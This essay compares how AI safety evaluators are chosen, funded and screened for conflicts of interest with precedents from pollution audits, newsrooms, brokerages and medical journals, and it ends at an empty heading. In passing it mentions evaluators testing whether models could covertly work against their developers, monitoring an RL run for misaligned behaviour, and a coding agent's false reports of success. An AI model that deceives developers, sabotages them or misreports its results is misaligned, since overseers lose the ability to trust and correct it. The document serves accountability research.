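Plants in the new system also polluted less than the others, by an average of 0.21 standard deviations about six months after the last audits. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*, a summary from the economists' research network, puts the reduction at 28 per cent. It came mostly from water pollution and from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the legal limits barely rose. That fits how the regulator punished violations. It threatened to close plants or cut off their power in more than 70 per cent of cases where readings exceeded ten times the limit, but in under 10 per cent of cases just above the limit.

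The size of the fall is less certain than the effect on reporting. A few plants in the old system had extremely high readings, and when the researchers capped those readings, the estimated fall shrank to between 0.11 and 0.14 standard deviations.

### Four changes tested as one package

The researchers introduced random assignment, central payment, back-checks and the bonus together, so the experiment can't show how much each contributed. They had too few plants to test them separately.

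The bonus is a partial exception, because it started a year after the rest. Reported pollution at plants in the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations just as the bonus began. This suggests that the bonus made auditors more accurate, but it wasn't randomised, and something else could have changed at the same time. There is also tentative evidence that back-checks improved accuracy. At plants in the old system, auditors reported more accurately if one of their clients had recently had a back-check.

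Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Auditors could pocket a higher fee and keep inventing readings if nobody checked them. If plants could still choose their auditor, auditors would still benefit from a reputation for leniency, despite the checks. And a randomly assigned auditor would still skip measurements if the fee didn't cover them. The argument is plausible, and it implies that anyone who copies only the random assignment or only the pooled payment can't rely on Gujarat's results.

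The reform cost about $1,300 per plant, and the researchers tentatively valued the cleaner air and water at $7,300. Gujarat extended random assignment to the whole state in 2015. Software now picks the auditor, and plants pay a fixed fee. J-PAL gives no figures for how accurate audits have been since then. The researchers warned that the benefits might fade if back-checkers began to collude with auditors.

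### Proposals for AI

Kalkar and colleagues want a similar separation for "independent verification organisations", licensed groups of experts that would check whether an AI system meets specified requirements. The law would require AI companies to pay into a fund in advance. An oversight body would decide which organisations qualify, and a separately governed administrator would assign and pay them.

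Organisations would bid for each evaluation by submitting a plan. A committee would reject technically inadequate plans before comparing prices. The company could object that an evaluator had a documented conflict of interest or lacked the right skills, but it could not pick a replacement.

Under this design, the administrator would pay the evaluator for finishing agreed stages of work, whatever the findings, and would not need to see them. Evaluators would get no bonus for finding more faults, since a bonus would tempt them to exaggerate. A protected reserve would fund repeat tests, and neither the companies nor the original evaluator could veto its use.

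The main difference from the Gujarat scheme is that the committee has discretion over who does the evaluation. The committee could match an evaluator's skills to the task, which a simple lottery can't do, but evaluators would then have a reason to please the committee. Kalkar and colleagues suggest rotation as one way to divide work among several qualified bidders, which would reduce this problem.

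Brundage and colleagues are less specific about payment in their auditing proposal. They call for urgent work on alternatives that would make auditors less dependent on the companies they audit. They also recommend a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" that could revoke accreditation, modelled on the American board that oversees the auditors of public companies. This body could do some of what back-checks did in Gujarat, although inspecting an auditor's work is a weaker check than repeating the measurements.

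New American laws leave the choice of evaluator to the companies. Illinois will require large developers to have a yearly independent audit from 2028, but as Charnock and colleagues note, the developer hires the auditor. Under a law passed in September 2026, California will approve verification organisations, but companies don't have to use one.

### Who chooses evaluators now

OpenAI picked all four organisations in its November 2026 programme and agreed a different task with each:

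| Evaluator | Task at OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it |
| Goodfire | Analyse the inner workings of models to monitor and debug training |
| METR | Look for misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; a further test of its monitoring system is planned |
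| Transluce | Review OpenAI's own alignment tests |

Mowshowitz considers all four good choices, but he thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work because its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned OpenAI down. An outside administrator would presumably want to know about such talks before assigning Goodfire to OpenAI. Apollo Research had worked with OpenAI on several earlier studies, which gives its staff useful experience but also a relationship to protect.

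Changing who pays would not be enough, because a developer can still choose its evaluator, as OpenAI did when it chose METR without paying it. METR can set its own priorities only within one training run and the agreed access. Anthropic also chose METR and Accenture.

Companies still choose and pay their own auditors under the White House Accord, a set of voluntary commitments from September 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX have agreed to "hire an external auditor to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post. Each will also aim to have an independent committee of its board meet by 31 January 2027 to review compliance. Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* that no deadline requires the auditors to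 finish their work. A company could also meet the December deadline by hiring the auditor it expected to be most lenient.

### Would the Gujarat system work for AI?

Gujarat had 42 audit firms in the first year of the experiment, all certified to do the same job. AI has far fewer qualified evaluators, and they specialise. A lottery might send Goodfire's experts on the inner workings of models to test a company's security. If the administrator drew only from organisations suited to the task, it might have only one or two to choose from.

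Even with only two evaluators, choosing between them at random would stop a company from rewarding the more lenient one with more work. But the administrator could hardly dismiss a careless evaluator if nobody could replace it, and fear of losing future work may have helped keep Gujarat's auditors honest. Random selection also can't remove ties that most candidates share. Kalkar and colleagues note that the pool of evaluators overlaps heavily with AI companies' staff, and that the two groups often have the same friends and similar ideas about risk.

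Yearly draws would also waste effort, because an embedded team needs time to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments in fields where auditors need time to learn about the firms they audit. A team could serve one nonrenewable term of, say, three years.

Measurement is a harder problem. Gujarat's back-checkers could measure the same pollutant at the same outlet and compare it with a legal limit, but AI evaluators have no agreed way to measure, for example, how likely a model is to deceive its developers. Two competent teams could reach different answers, and a bonus for matching the other team would encourage both to give the conventional answer.

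Some AI evaluations would be easier to check. In the invented study of 500 coding tasks, a second team could rerun 100 of them on the same version of the agent and grade the results itself. This would probably expose an evaluator who had dismissed false reports of success as ambiguous, but it would not expose one who had let the company choose easy tasks, because the second team would repeat the same tasks. Kalkar and colleagues propose that standards bodies separate the questions evaluators can already answer reliably from those they can't, and that evaluators be allowed to report that the evidence is insufficient.

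Accurate reports must also carry consequences. In the year before the experiment, Gujarat's regulator cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the plants studied. Under a voluntary accord, an AI company that received a bad report might suffer only embarrassment, and it could refuse to admit an evaluator it hadn't chosen. Even in Gujarat, where plants risked closure if they didn't submit an audit, roughly 30 per cent submitted none in a given year. Kalkar and colleagues therefore propose an arbitration authority with the power to order a company to hand over information.

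Someone also has to run the pool. In Gujarat, the researchers raised the money and assigned the auditors, and they didn't depend on the plants for future work. A government agency could compel AI companies to pay, but it might favour findings that suited its policies. Kalkar and colleagues would exclude companies and evaluators from governing the fund and have a publicly accountable body approve its budget. They add that an oversight body outside government might be better protected from political changes. Whoever ran the fund would still become the evaluators' most important customer, so evaluators could shape their reports to please the administrator instead of the company. Published rules and a lottery among equally qualified bidders would limit this.

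Companies could try a version of this without waiting for a law. The six that signed the Accord could each pay three years of fees in advance and let an outside body assign their auditors.

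## Firewalls and independent boards in newsrooms, brokerages and medical research

An outside body that assigns evaluators can stop AI companies from picking lenient ones, but most evaluators also raise other money, and someone on staff has to keep those funders happy. A firewall is a rule or structure that keeps the people who deal with funders out of research decisions. Newspapers, investment banks and medical journals have tried different versions, and some have worked much better than others.

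### The parts of a firewall

Suppose the director of a small institute negotiates a grant from an AI company in the morning and edits a report on the company's coding agent in the afternoon. She will know as she edits that a harsh summary might lose her the grant and force her to lay off half the staff. A firewall splits her job between two directors, neither of whom can give the other orders. One raises money, and the other decides on the research questions, methods and wording.

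The split achieves little if both sides report to a chief executive who cares mainly about income. The research director therefore needs to report directly to a board that hires her and alone can dismiss her. Funders also have to stay away from the findings while the work is under way. A company that needs to check a draft for factual errors can send written comments, which the institute can keep on file.

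Pay can also compromise independence, because researchers who get a bonus when the institute's income rises have a reason to please even funders they have never met. Funders should not appoint or remove board members, because a funder with that power could replace the people who maintain all the other barriers.

Even a complete firewall does little about renewal, because the funder can still read the published report.

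### The Los Angeles Times and the Staples Center

On 10 October 1999 the *Los Angeles Times* devoted a 168-page issue of its Sunday magazine to the Staples Center, a new sports arena in the city. The paper had agreed to split the profits from the issue's advertising with the arena but had not told its readers or most of its journalists.

*Crossing the Line* (1999), the Los Angeles Times' investigation of itself, traces the deal to a sponsorship contract. The arena wanted $2 million to $3 million a year from each of its main sponsors, which was more than the Times would pay. They settled on about $1.6 million a year for five years. Half would be cash, $500,000 would be free advertising, and the remaining $300,000 or so would come from the arena's share of the profits on joint projects. The magazine became the first of these projects.

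Mark Willes, who ran the paper's parent company and had spent 15 years as a cereal executive, had promised to use "a bazooka, if necessary" on the wall between the newsroom and the business side. He had also attached business managers to sections of the paper. Kathryn Downing, who signed the contract and later became publisher, did not tell the editor, Michael Parks, about the profit-sharing. She later said this was deliberate, because nobody could doubt the independence of journalists who knew nothing about the deal.

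This argument has some merit, since a reporter who has never heard of a payment can't slant a story to protect it. But readers who later learned of the deal had no way to check who had known. The secrecy also kept Parks, the person best placed to object, from learning of the deal earlier. By his own rough recollection, he found out in mid-September and told Downing that the arrangement was unacceptable. If he had the date right, the printers had finished only some of the covers by then. Neither he nor Downing stopped the magazine or published a disclosure. After the *New York Times* reported the deal, more than 300 *Los Angeles Times* journalists signed a petition demanding an apology, and Downing apologised.

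Editors at other newspapers said that this could not have happened at theirs, because their news and business departments talked to each other. A firewall should therefore block instructions and favours but still let the editor know where the money comes from. Parks's objections may have had more effect on a second proposal. The Los Angeles Times' *Another Staples-Like Proposal Was Made to Times* (1999) describes a plan to share profits on a special section about the 2000 Democratic convention. Parks told Downing that the paper couldn't do it, and both say that this ended the idea before the scandal broke, but others at an October meeting remembered it as still open.

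The paper's investigation had a much stricter firewall than its magazine did. The paper's media critic, David Shaw, interviewed more than 125 people, and a retired managing editor came back to edit the story. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A Business Deal Done --a Controversy Born*, only three other people saw it before publication, all production editors whom the two men had chosen. The editor, the publisher and the head of the parent company had to wait for the printed paper. An AI safety institute studying its own largest funder could likewise bring in an outside editor and decide in advance who may see the draft.

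The affair is stronger evidence that a secret deal damages trust than that money changed coverage. Shaw thought the magazine felt promotional, but he did not establish that anyone had softened an article to benefit the arena.

### Advertisers and car recalls

*Advertising Spending and Media Bias* provides better evidence on slant. It compares car makers' advertising in American newspapers with the newspapers' coverage of safety recalls between 2000 and 2014. Recalls make a good test because the advertiser wants less coverage and readers want to know whether their cars are safe. Newspapers gave less coverage to recalls by manufacturers that had advertised with them more regularly over the previous two years.

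Nobody assigned the advertising at random, so something else could explain part of the pattern. But car makers probably advertise most where they sell the most cars, and readers there have more reason to want news of a recall, which would tend to increase coverage. Many of these newspapers presumably had some customary separation between advertising and news, and it did not remove the effect. The comparison can't show how the influence worked, and an editor worried about the budget could have dropped a recall story without hearing from anyone in advertising.

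### Rules for donors to newsrooms

Dick Tofel, the former president of the nonprofit newsroom ProPublica, thinks that rules designed for advertisers adapt "quite easily and naturally" to donors. He considers neither kind of money inherently more corrupting than the other (Cattel, 2026, *Dick Tofel on Protecting Editorial Independence in Nonprofit Journalism*). He may be right, but the Columbia Journalism Review notes that a traditional newspaper never has just one advertiser, while nonprofit outlets often begin with one funder or a handful. An angry donor can therefore do more damage to a nonprofit outlet than an angry advertiser can do to a newspaper.

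The Institute for Nonprofit News (INN), an American association, requires its members to publish a policy on editorial independence. In *Our Editorial Independence Policy*, Retraction Watch uses INN's standard wording to promise "a firewall between news coverage decisions and sources of all revenue" and gives donors no right to review articles. INN also asks, in its *Membership Standards*, whether an outlet includes such a policy in its grant agreements. This is useful because a donor who has signed the policy can't later say he expected to be consulted. INN members generally name everyone who gives $5,000 or more in a year and limit anonymous gifts to 15 per cent of revenue.

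In a 2015 survey by the American Press Institute, only 13 per cent of nonprofit outlets had a written policy on independence and asked funders to make it part of the grant agreement. Another 22 per cent had a written policy but left it out of the agreement, and 43 per cent had nothing in writing. In a later survey by the research organisation NORC and its partners, described in the Columbia Journalism Review, around half of 293 nonprofit outlets had written guidelines on what money they would accept, and 68 per cent had a written policy on disclosing funders. Of 138 commercial newsrooms that had taken grants, 72 per cent had no disclosure policy. The two surveys used different questions, so they don't show whether practice improved. Neither tested whether outlets with policies covered their donors more critically.

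An organisation can easily adopt a policy without thinking much about it. The Lakeville Journal's *Conflict of Interest Policy* still has the template's placeholder, "MEMBER ORGANIZATION FULL NAME", where the organisation's name should be, though the paper may follow the policy carefully.

NYU Ethics and Journalism's *Ethically Navigating Editorial Relationships with Newsroom Donors* recommends that donors not approach a reporter directly unless the reporter has asked for an interview, and that reporters tell their editor if a donor contacts them. These rules take almost no effort to follow, and they let someone other than the reporter deal with the donor.

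Funders can also build firewalls. In November 2026 the Poynter Institute, a nonprofit that trains journalists, released a toolkit for funders with a policy they can adapt and realistic cases to work through. Editor & Publisher's *Poynter releases new conflict of interest guidelines for journalism funders* explains that a foundation's board members, staff and donors often have close ties to organisations that its grantees report on. A newsroom may not know that a trustee of its main funder also sits on the board of the hospital it is investigating. Only the foundation can keep that trustee out of the decision on the newsroom's next grant. A foundation that supports AI evaluators could likewise keep trustees who own shares in AI companies out of decisions on the evaluators' grants. The toolkit is voluntary, and it is too new to know whether funders will follow it.

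### Stock analysts and investment bankers

The best evidence on firewalls comes from brokerages. An investment bank earns fees by helping companies sell shares and bonds and by advising them on mergers. It may also employ analysts who tell investors whether to buy those companies' shares. If an analyst recommends selling, the bank could lose a client.

In 2001 New York's attorney general, Eliot Spitzer, began investigating the bank Merrill Lynch and its internet analyst Henry Blodget. The investigation led to the Global Settlement of 2003, under which 12 banks paid more than $1.4 billion, according to IR Impact's *Analyst settlements and bad banking behavior* (2014).

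The settlement was much more specific than a newsroom's policy. Analysts and bankers had to report to different managers. Bankers lost their say over which companies analysts covered and how much analysts earned, and a committee had to approve changes to recommendations. The banks also had to buy research from independent firms and offer it to their customers.

Corwin, Larocque and Stegemoller (2017), in *Investment banking relationships and analyst affiliation bias*, tested what this achieved, using recommendations from 1998 to 2009. They measured how far each analyst's recommendation differed from the median for the same stock. If the median is 3 on a five-point scale and an analyst gives the stock a 4, her relative recommendation is +1. The bias is the gap in relative recommendations between analysts whose bank had recently done business with the company and analysts whose bank had not.

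Before the settlement, analysts at the 12 banks and elsewhere were too favourable to companies with ties to their bank. Afterwards, this bias fell by as much as 81 per cent at the 12 banks but stayed strong at others. *Investment Banking Relationships and Analyst Affiliation Bias* (Larocque, 2017) reports that analysts at these other banks continued to give such companies more positive recommendations and fewer negative ones.

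This comparison helps separate the settlement's effect from that of rule changes the industry's self-regulatory bodies made for all firms at about the same time, also to separate research from banking. The experience of banks outside the settlement suggests that the rules alone had very little effect.

The study still can't show which part of the settlement worked. The 12 banks had paid large penalties and knew that regulators were watching them, and the researchers stress that biased research had become more costly for those banks. Regulators also targeted major firms rather than choosing banks at random, and those firms may have had more to lose from another scandal.

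Larocque also reports that just after the settlement, the remaining bias at the 12 banks came from analysts who already worked there. Analysts hired later showed none, and by the end of the period the bias had disappeared. At the other banks, new and old analysts were equally biased. An organisation that builds a firewall around its existing staff may therefore have to retrain them or wait years for the full benefit.

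A firewall can stop a bank's clients from influencing research, but somebody else then has to pay for it. IR Impact argues that the settlement ended the business model behind much equity research, which had depended on investment banking. One alternative that grew up afterwards was research that companies commissioned about themselves, which has an even more direct conflict of interest. *The Global Settlement, All-Star Analyst Departures* cites work by Guan, Lu and Wong, who found that an exceptionally large number of top-ranked analysts left the profession after the settlement changed how banks paid them.

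Analysts' career interests could also bias their forecasts. Serafeim, Wu and a colleague (2017) studied analysts who forecast the earnings of banks, which are also the firms most likely to hire them. For a bank that might employ them, these analysts made a relatively optimistic first forecast of the year and a relatively pessimistic last one, which would make it easier for the bank to beat expectations. The pattern became stronger after the settlement, and analysts who showed more of it were more likely to move to a more prestigious bank. AI safety evaluators may face a similar incentive because they often have the skills that AI companies hire for, and a firewall inside their own organization would not remove that incentive.

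Regulators later relaxed some of the settlement's provisions (Wu, Wilson and Wu, 2017, *Was the Global Settlement Effective in Mitigating Systematic Bias*). In 2014 the brokerage industry's regulator fined ten banks, seven of which had been part of the settlement, for using their analysts to seek investment banking work from the retailer Toys "R" Us. The fines came five years after the last recommendations Corwin and colleagues studied, so the improvement they found may not have lasted everywhere.

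### JAMA's independent statisticians

Medical journals can set conditions for publishing a drug company's research, though they have no power over how the company organises it. In July 2005 *JAMA*, the journal of the American Medical Association, began to require that a statistician at an academic institution independently analyse the data from any industry-sponsored trial. Its editor, Catherine DeAngelis, told American Medical News (2010) that if anyone questioned the analysis, she could call the dean of the statistician's institution. Questions about a company statistician's analysis would instead go to an employer with a stake in the result.

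The rule covered only the analysis and left the design of the trial to the company. Companies could also avoid the rule by publishing elsewhere, because no other major medical journal adopted it.

Wager, Mhaskar and colleagues (2010), in *JAMA Published Fewer Industry-Funded Studies*, checked whether companies did so. They counted the randomised trials in *JAMA* and two rival journals for three years before and after the change, and recorded how many had any industry funding or support.

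| Journal | Trials with industry money or supplies, July 2002 to June 2005 | July 2005 to June 2008 |
|---|---|---|
| *JAMA* | 107 of 178 (60%) | 63 of 133 (47%) |
| *New England Journal of Medicine* | 155 of 258 (60%) | 196 of 276 (71%) |
| *The Lancet* | 106 of 199 (53%) | 129 of 210 (61%) |

This suggests that companies took their trials to journals with looser requirements, and a boycott had been rumoured, but the breakdown by type of funding is puzzling. Trials funded only by industry fell from 49 to 39 at *JAMA*, but their share of the total barely changed because the journal was publishing fewer trials altogether. Trials with mixed funding fell from 23 to 5, and those for which a company supplied only drugs or equipment fell from 35 to 19. Academic statisticians usually analyse such trials anyway, so the rule should have affected them least. Wager and colleagues had no figures on submissions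 by funding source, so they couldn't tell whether companies sent *JAMA* fewer trials or *JAMA* accepted fewer of them.

*JAMA* dropped the requirement in 2013. Its new editor, Howard Bauchner, cited better reporting standards and greater openness about data, according to American Medical News (2013). Applied Clinical Trials reported that the journal had reviewed two years of independent analyses and found that they led to no "meaningful changes" in results.

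That is a weaker reason than it seems to doubt that the rule was worth the trouble. Companies may have analysed their data more carefully because they knew that someone would check, much as Gujarat's auditors became more accurate when they expected repeat measurements. Companies with something to hide may also have gone to another journal. To rule out these explanations, *JAMA* would have needed independent analyses of trials that were never submitted to it.

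An AI evaluator that is the only one to adopt strict rules could have the same problem, because companies can turn to a less strict competitor. The rules may make the evaluator's own reports more trustworthy, but those companies' models will get no stricter scrutiny unless a regulator or a large group of evaluators insists on the same terms.

### Boards that depend on the same money

Someone has to defend the firewall when a funder or chief executive wants an exception. At the *Los Angeles Times* that person was the editor, whose boss, the publisher, had made the deal. A board can protect a research director better, as long as funders have no power over it.

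Board members can choose their own successors, or universities and professional societies can nominate them. Staggered fixed terms make it harder to replace the whole board at once. A member should lose her seat early only for stated misconduct, after a vote by a large majority of the others. The board hires the research director, much as the Scott Trust appoints the *Guardian*'s editor. It also sets her pay and hears staff complaints about pressure. The board should not approve individual findings, because that would give funders another group to lobby.

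The American Medical Association created a committee of this kind in 1999, after dismissing *JAMA*'s editor over a paper on students' ideas of what counts as sex. The committee stands between the association's management and the journal's editor.

A board can learn of a decision too late to use its formal powers. When Rupert Murdoch's News Corporation bought the publisher of the *Wall Street Journal* in 2007, it agreed to a five-member committee, paid by the company, that had to approve the appointment or dismissal of the top editors. In April 2008 the managing editor, Marcus Brauchli, resigned under pressure from the new owners, and the committee learned of it only after he had agreed to go. The committee complained, but it could not veto a resignation. A research institute could avoid this problem by requiring its board to interview any departing research director before the resignation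 takes effect.

Money is a harder problem, even when no funder chose the directors. Suppose one foundation pays $2.4 million of an institute's $4 million budget and dislikes a forthcoming report. The directors may have no personal ties to the foundation and receive no fees, but they are responsible for keeping the institute open. If the foundation leaves, they might have to dismiss more than half the staff. Conscientious directors could delay the report to protect those jobs. A year's reserves would protect the report more than another independent director would.

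Directors may also depend on the funder through their own jobs. The Lakeville Journal's policy requires a majority of disinterested directors to approve a transaction in which another director has a stake. An AI safety institute could struggle to assemble that majority. Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the field's philanthropy that a board of leading researchers would probably include several whose own institutes rely on it. The institute could instead fill some seats with statisticians, retired judges or auditors from other industries. They would know less about AI, but they could judge whether a funder had interfered.

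A ten-person institute can't afford to duplicate every management post, but it could still give its lead researcher the final say on wording, have the board's chair deal with the largest funder, and publish a log of all funder comments on drafts. The experience of the banks outside the settlement suggests that even these modest rules need someone outside the institute who can check compliance and impose penalties.

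## Conflict-of-interest rules at AI evaluators

Even with a firewall between funders and researchers, a researcher may own shares in the company she is assessing, be married to one of its managers or hope to work there. An evaluator can disclose such a tie so that readers can allow for it, or keep the researcher out of the work it affects, which is called recusal.

### The AEF-1 standard

AI evaluators have written a shared standard that sets conditions for their own independence, AEF-1 (*Minimum Operating Conditions for Independent Third Party AI Evaluations*). The AI Evaluator Forum, an association that Transluce founded and chairs, published it on 4 December 2025, according to Transluce's *Governance*. The Forum's founding members include METR, AVERI, the research organisation RAND and SecureBio, which tests whether AI models could help someone cause biological harm. *The AI Evaluation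 Ecosystem* (2026) reports that the European AI Office endorsed key provisions of the standard. The lead author works for Transluce, and his co-authors include staff of METR and SecureBio. These evaluators know the work well, but they also had a reason to choose conditions they could already meet.

AEF-1 applies to one evaluation at a time. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) summarises it as requiring that evaluators have enough access, computing power and time, and that they control the scope, methods and presentation of results. SecureBio meets the last condition by controlling the analysis and wording of its public reports, although developers see them before publication.

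Three requirements deal directly with conflicts of interest. The assessed company must not have organisational or financial control over the evaluator. The evaluator must publish and follow a conflict-of-interest policy. It must also have "clearly disclosed potential conflicts of interest relevant to the evaluation", as quoted in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026).

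The evaluator then answers a checklist about the evaluation. One question is whether any staff working on it "simultaneously work for the system provider or its direct competitors". The evaluator also has to disclose any equity stake held in it by a competitor of the assessed company.

AEF-1 doesn't prohibit evaluators from taking payment from the companies they assess. SecureBio, which helped write the standard and has adopted it, asks some companies to cover its costs but never accepts money that depends on the results. The standard's requirement to disclose conflicts of interest doesn't bar people with conflicts from taking part in an evaluation. Any rules on recusal are in each evaluator's own policy.

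### Fixed rules at Transluce and a test of trust at METR

Transluce relies mainly on fixed rules. It accepts no money that would give a funder editorial control or put an area of research off limits. The organisation itself holds no equity in AI developers or other assets tied directly to their value, so a report that damages a developer can't reduce Transluce's savings. It applies these rules to the OpenAI Foundation as well as to OpenAI.

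At Transluce, staff, board members and contractors who carry out or oversee an evaluation of a system must report potential conflicts. It then recuses the person or checks their work more closely. At a minimum, it recuses anyone who works for the developer or has a "significant financial interest" in it, including through a spouse, partner or dependant.

The minimum rule has gaps. Transluce doesn't define "significant", so readers can't tell whether $5,000 of Microsoft shares would count. The rule bars people from carrying out an evaluation but does not mention overseeing one, so a manager with shares would have to report them but might still be allowed to oversee the evaluation. The rule also covers only shares in the developer being evaluated. Someone with $2 million of Anthropic shares could evaluate OpenAI, Anthropic's closest rival, unless Transluce added a restriction.

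METR relies instead on its broader test of whether a reasonable outsider who saw a full list of potential conflicts would trust the assessment materially less. It promises to mitigate conflicts where possible and disclose the rest in its reports.

Suppose three people are about to assess Anthropic. One owns $2 million of its shares, another is discussing a job there, and the third has a brother who works there. Transluce's minimum rule requires recusing only the shareholder, though Transluce might choose to recuse the others too. Under METR's test, the job talks would probably count as heavily as the shares, and people could reasonably disagree about the brother.

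METR's test can deal with ties that no rule anticipated. Its weakness is that METR's own staff have to imagine how an outsider would see a tie. People who have worked around AI companies for years may see nothing odd in a friendship that would trouble an outsider. METR could reduce this problem by showing the list to a few people from outside the field. Fixed rules are easier for outsiders to check, and an evaluator could sensibly use both.

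### The Forum's letter on embedded evaluators

Six days after AI companies pledged in September 2026 to admit embedded evaluators, the Forum published an open letter on the terms they should offer. The signatories, who now number more than 200, include the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell and the heads of several evaluators. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026) sets out five conditions:

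- Evaluators keep full editorial control, and disclose and mitigate conflicts of interest. AI companies do not own or govern them, have no other significant commercial business with them, and offer no reward that depends on the findings.
- Companies embed several organisations with different expertise and let them report disagreements, both with one another and with company staff.
- Evaluators disclose their methods, findings, access and terms, subject to limited redactions, and can speak directly to the company's board.
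- Companies do not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering findings, for example by suing them, and evaluators can be confident of staying funded even if a company dislikes their conclusions.
- Evaluators get the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, including candid one-to-one conversations with staff.

The letter is stricter than AEF-1 on ownership. It rules out ownership or governance by any AI company, while AEF-1's rule on control covers only the company being assessed. The letter's condition on other business would also be awkward for Anthropic's arrangement with Accenture, which has a large business helping other companies use Anthropic's models. But the letter is not binding, and it does not specify which personal conflicts evaluators should disclose or how to mitigate them.

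### Former employers and future ones

In November 2026, Bak-Coleman mapped the ties between evaluators, donors and AI companies. People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. In a second post on 3 December, he went through the standard and concluded that it is full of loopholes.

He first complains that AEF-1 is 19 pages long and doesn't engage with the research on conflicts of interest, while a committee of medical journal editors covers the subject in about a page. The length is a poor argument because AEF-1 also covers access, resources and methods, but his specific objections are stronger.

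The checklist question about employment covers only people who work for an AI company during the evaluation. If a researcher who left OpenAI last month helped assess the company, the evaluator could still truthfully answer "No". Bak-Coleman gives the example of a METR researcher who had recently left OpenAI. METR credits him in its *Frontier Risk Report*, which covered OpenAI, but the report's checklist doesn't mention his old job. Another researcher consulted for OpenAI on the risks of AI persuasion, is listed as a contributor to the safety document for GPT-4o, and later co-wrote a Transluce report that evaluated GPT-4o.

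Medical and scientific journals do better here. *PNAS*, the journal of the US National Academy of Sciences, treats competing interests from the 48 months before submission as relevant. That rule would have required the METR researcher to disclose his old job, but it would not have barred him from the work. AEF-1's general duty to disclose potential conflicts arguably covers the old job too, since former colleagues and unsold shares could affect someone's judgement. But an evaluator that only works through the questions could miss it. The Forum could fix this by asking about the previous four years.

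Job offers are a harder case because the *PNAS* rule covers past relationships. In November 2026 METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Bak-Coleman points out that one of the evaluators was in talks with Anthropic about a job, though METR had answered "No" to the checklist question about simultaneous employment. His link leads to the disclosures in METR's report, so METR appears to have told readers about the talks even though the question didn't require it.

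Disclosure seems too weak a remedy when evaluators may seek jobs at the companies they assess. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers had to rely heavily on the evaluators' judgement. Nothing suggests that METR softened a finding, but stock analysts made forecasts that suited the banks most likely to hire them. American law generally bars federal employees from working on matters that affect a company with which they are negotiating a job.

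An evaluator could adopt the same rule and require staff to immediately report any approach from a company. On the company side, OpenAI lists conflict disclosures and "cool off periods" among its protocols for embedded assessors. A cooling-off period is normally a delay before someone can move between an evaluator and the company it assesses. It reduces the immediate reward for a mild report but also makes evaluation a less attractive job.

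### Goodfire and competitors' stakes

AEF-1 prohibits the assessed company from controlling the evaluator, but it does not prohibit that company's competitors from doing so. OpenAI could therefore control an evaluator that assessed Anthropic without breaking this requirement, although the evaluator would have to disclose any equity stake OpenAI held in it.

Goodfire's case shows why conflict-of-interest rules matter. Anthropic invested in the company in April 2025, and OpenAI named it as one of its four embedded assessors in November 2026. Bak-Coleman notes that the public announcements establish the investment and the assessment but do not show that Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. If Anthropic still holds its stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it in an evaluation that followed AEF-1.

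An evaluator with a stake in the company it assesses has a reason to be lenient, while an evaluator backed by that company's rival could be too harsh. Anthropic, an investor in Goodfire, might gain if Goodfire found serious faults in OpenAI's models, and it would value what Goodfire learns about how OpenAI trains them. The reported talks about OpenAI buying Goodfire could have made Goodfire more lenient. Readers can't know which pressure was stronger, so they can't assume the two cancel out. OpenAI presumably knew of Anthropic's investment, which Goodfire had announced, and accepted the risk of a hostile report, but the public has not agreed to rely on a report that may be too lenient.

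For comparison, Bak-Coleman cites the rules of the American Heart Association and the American College of Cardiology, which write guidelines for treating heart disease. Under these rules, a panel member's tie to a company is relevant if the company makes a product that competes with one in the guideline. A member with a relevant tie may join the discussion but may not vote on the affected recommendations.

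That rule works for one doctor on a panel, because the other members can decide without her. Anthropic's stake would be in Goodfire as a whole, so nobody at Goodfire would be free of the conflict and able to decide instead. OpenAI could ask another of its assessors to review Goodfire's conclusions, or Anthropic could sell its shares. The Forum's letter would bar Goodfire from the work if Anthropic owned or governed it, but the letter doesn't settle whether a small stake counts as ownership.

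### Relatives, friends and donors

Bak-Coleman says AEF-1 has a "soft spot" for family, friends and colleagues. In a hypothetical example, the founder of an AI company gives his shares to his sister, leaves the company and starts an evaluator that assesses it. Bak-Coleman argues that no specific question in the checklist would reveal the sister's shares. Transluce's minimum recusal rule would not cover them either, because it extends only to spouses, partners and dependants.

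A relative's job can matter as much as a relative's shares, as with the Hugging Face investigator whose husband later joined the board of OpenAI's foundation. The checklist's employment question covers only evaluation staff, so it would not cover a husband's position even if he held it during the evaluation. The general duty to disclose could still apply, but the evaluator would have to recognise the problem without being asked about it.

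Friendships are harder to regulate. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those companies' staff. Gyges praises METR for disclosing this but argues that it would probably have to withdraw from assessing Anthropic if it followed accountants' rules, which would generally treat an auditor as conflicted if she had lived with or dated the people she audited. A checklist could cover past partners and housemates, but hardly every friendship. METR's reasonable-outsider test suits these cases better, provided someone other than the friends applies it.

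Donors can also have stakes in AI companies that AEF-1 does not reveal. In the invented example, the siblings' father invests in the AI company and his charity funds the evaluator. Bak-Coleman has a point, because an evaluator can name its donors without disclosing their investments. Transluce's figures on gifts from AI company employees, for example, leave out investors who never worked for one. Medical journals are a less useful model here, since they generally require authors to name their funders and describe the funders' role, but not to list the funders' investments. An evaluator could ask anyone who supplies more than, say, 5 per cent of its income to declare large holdings in AI companies. That would show readers the holdings most likely to matter while protecting small donors' privacy.

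Bak-Coleman also objects that AEF-1 can't stop a company from using future access to influence an evaluator. No questionnaire about personal ties could prevent this.

### Would stricter rules leave enough experts?

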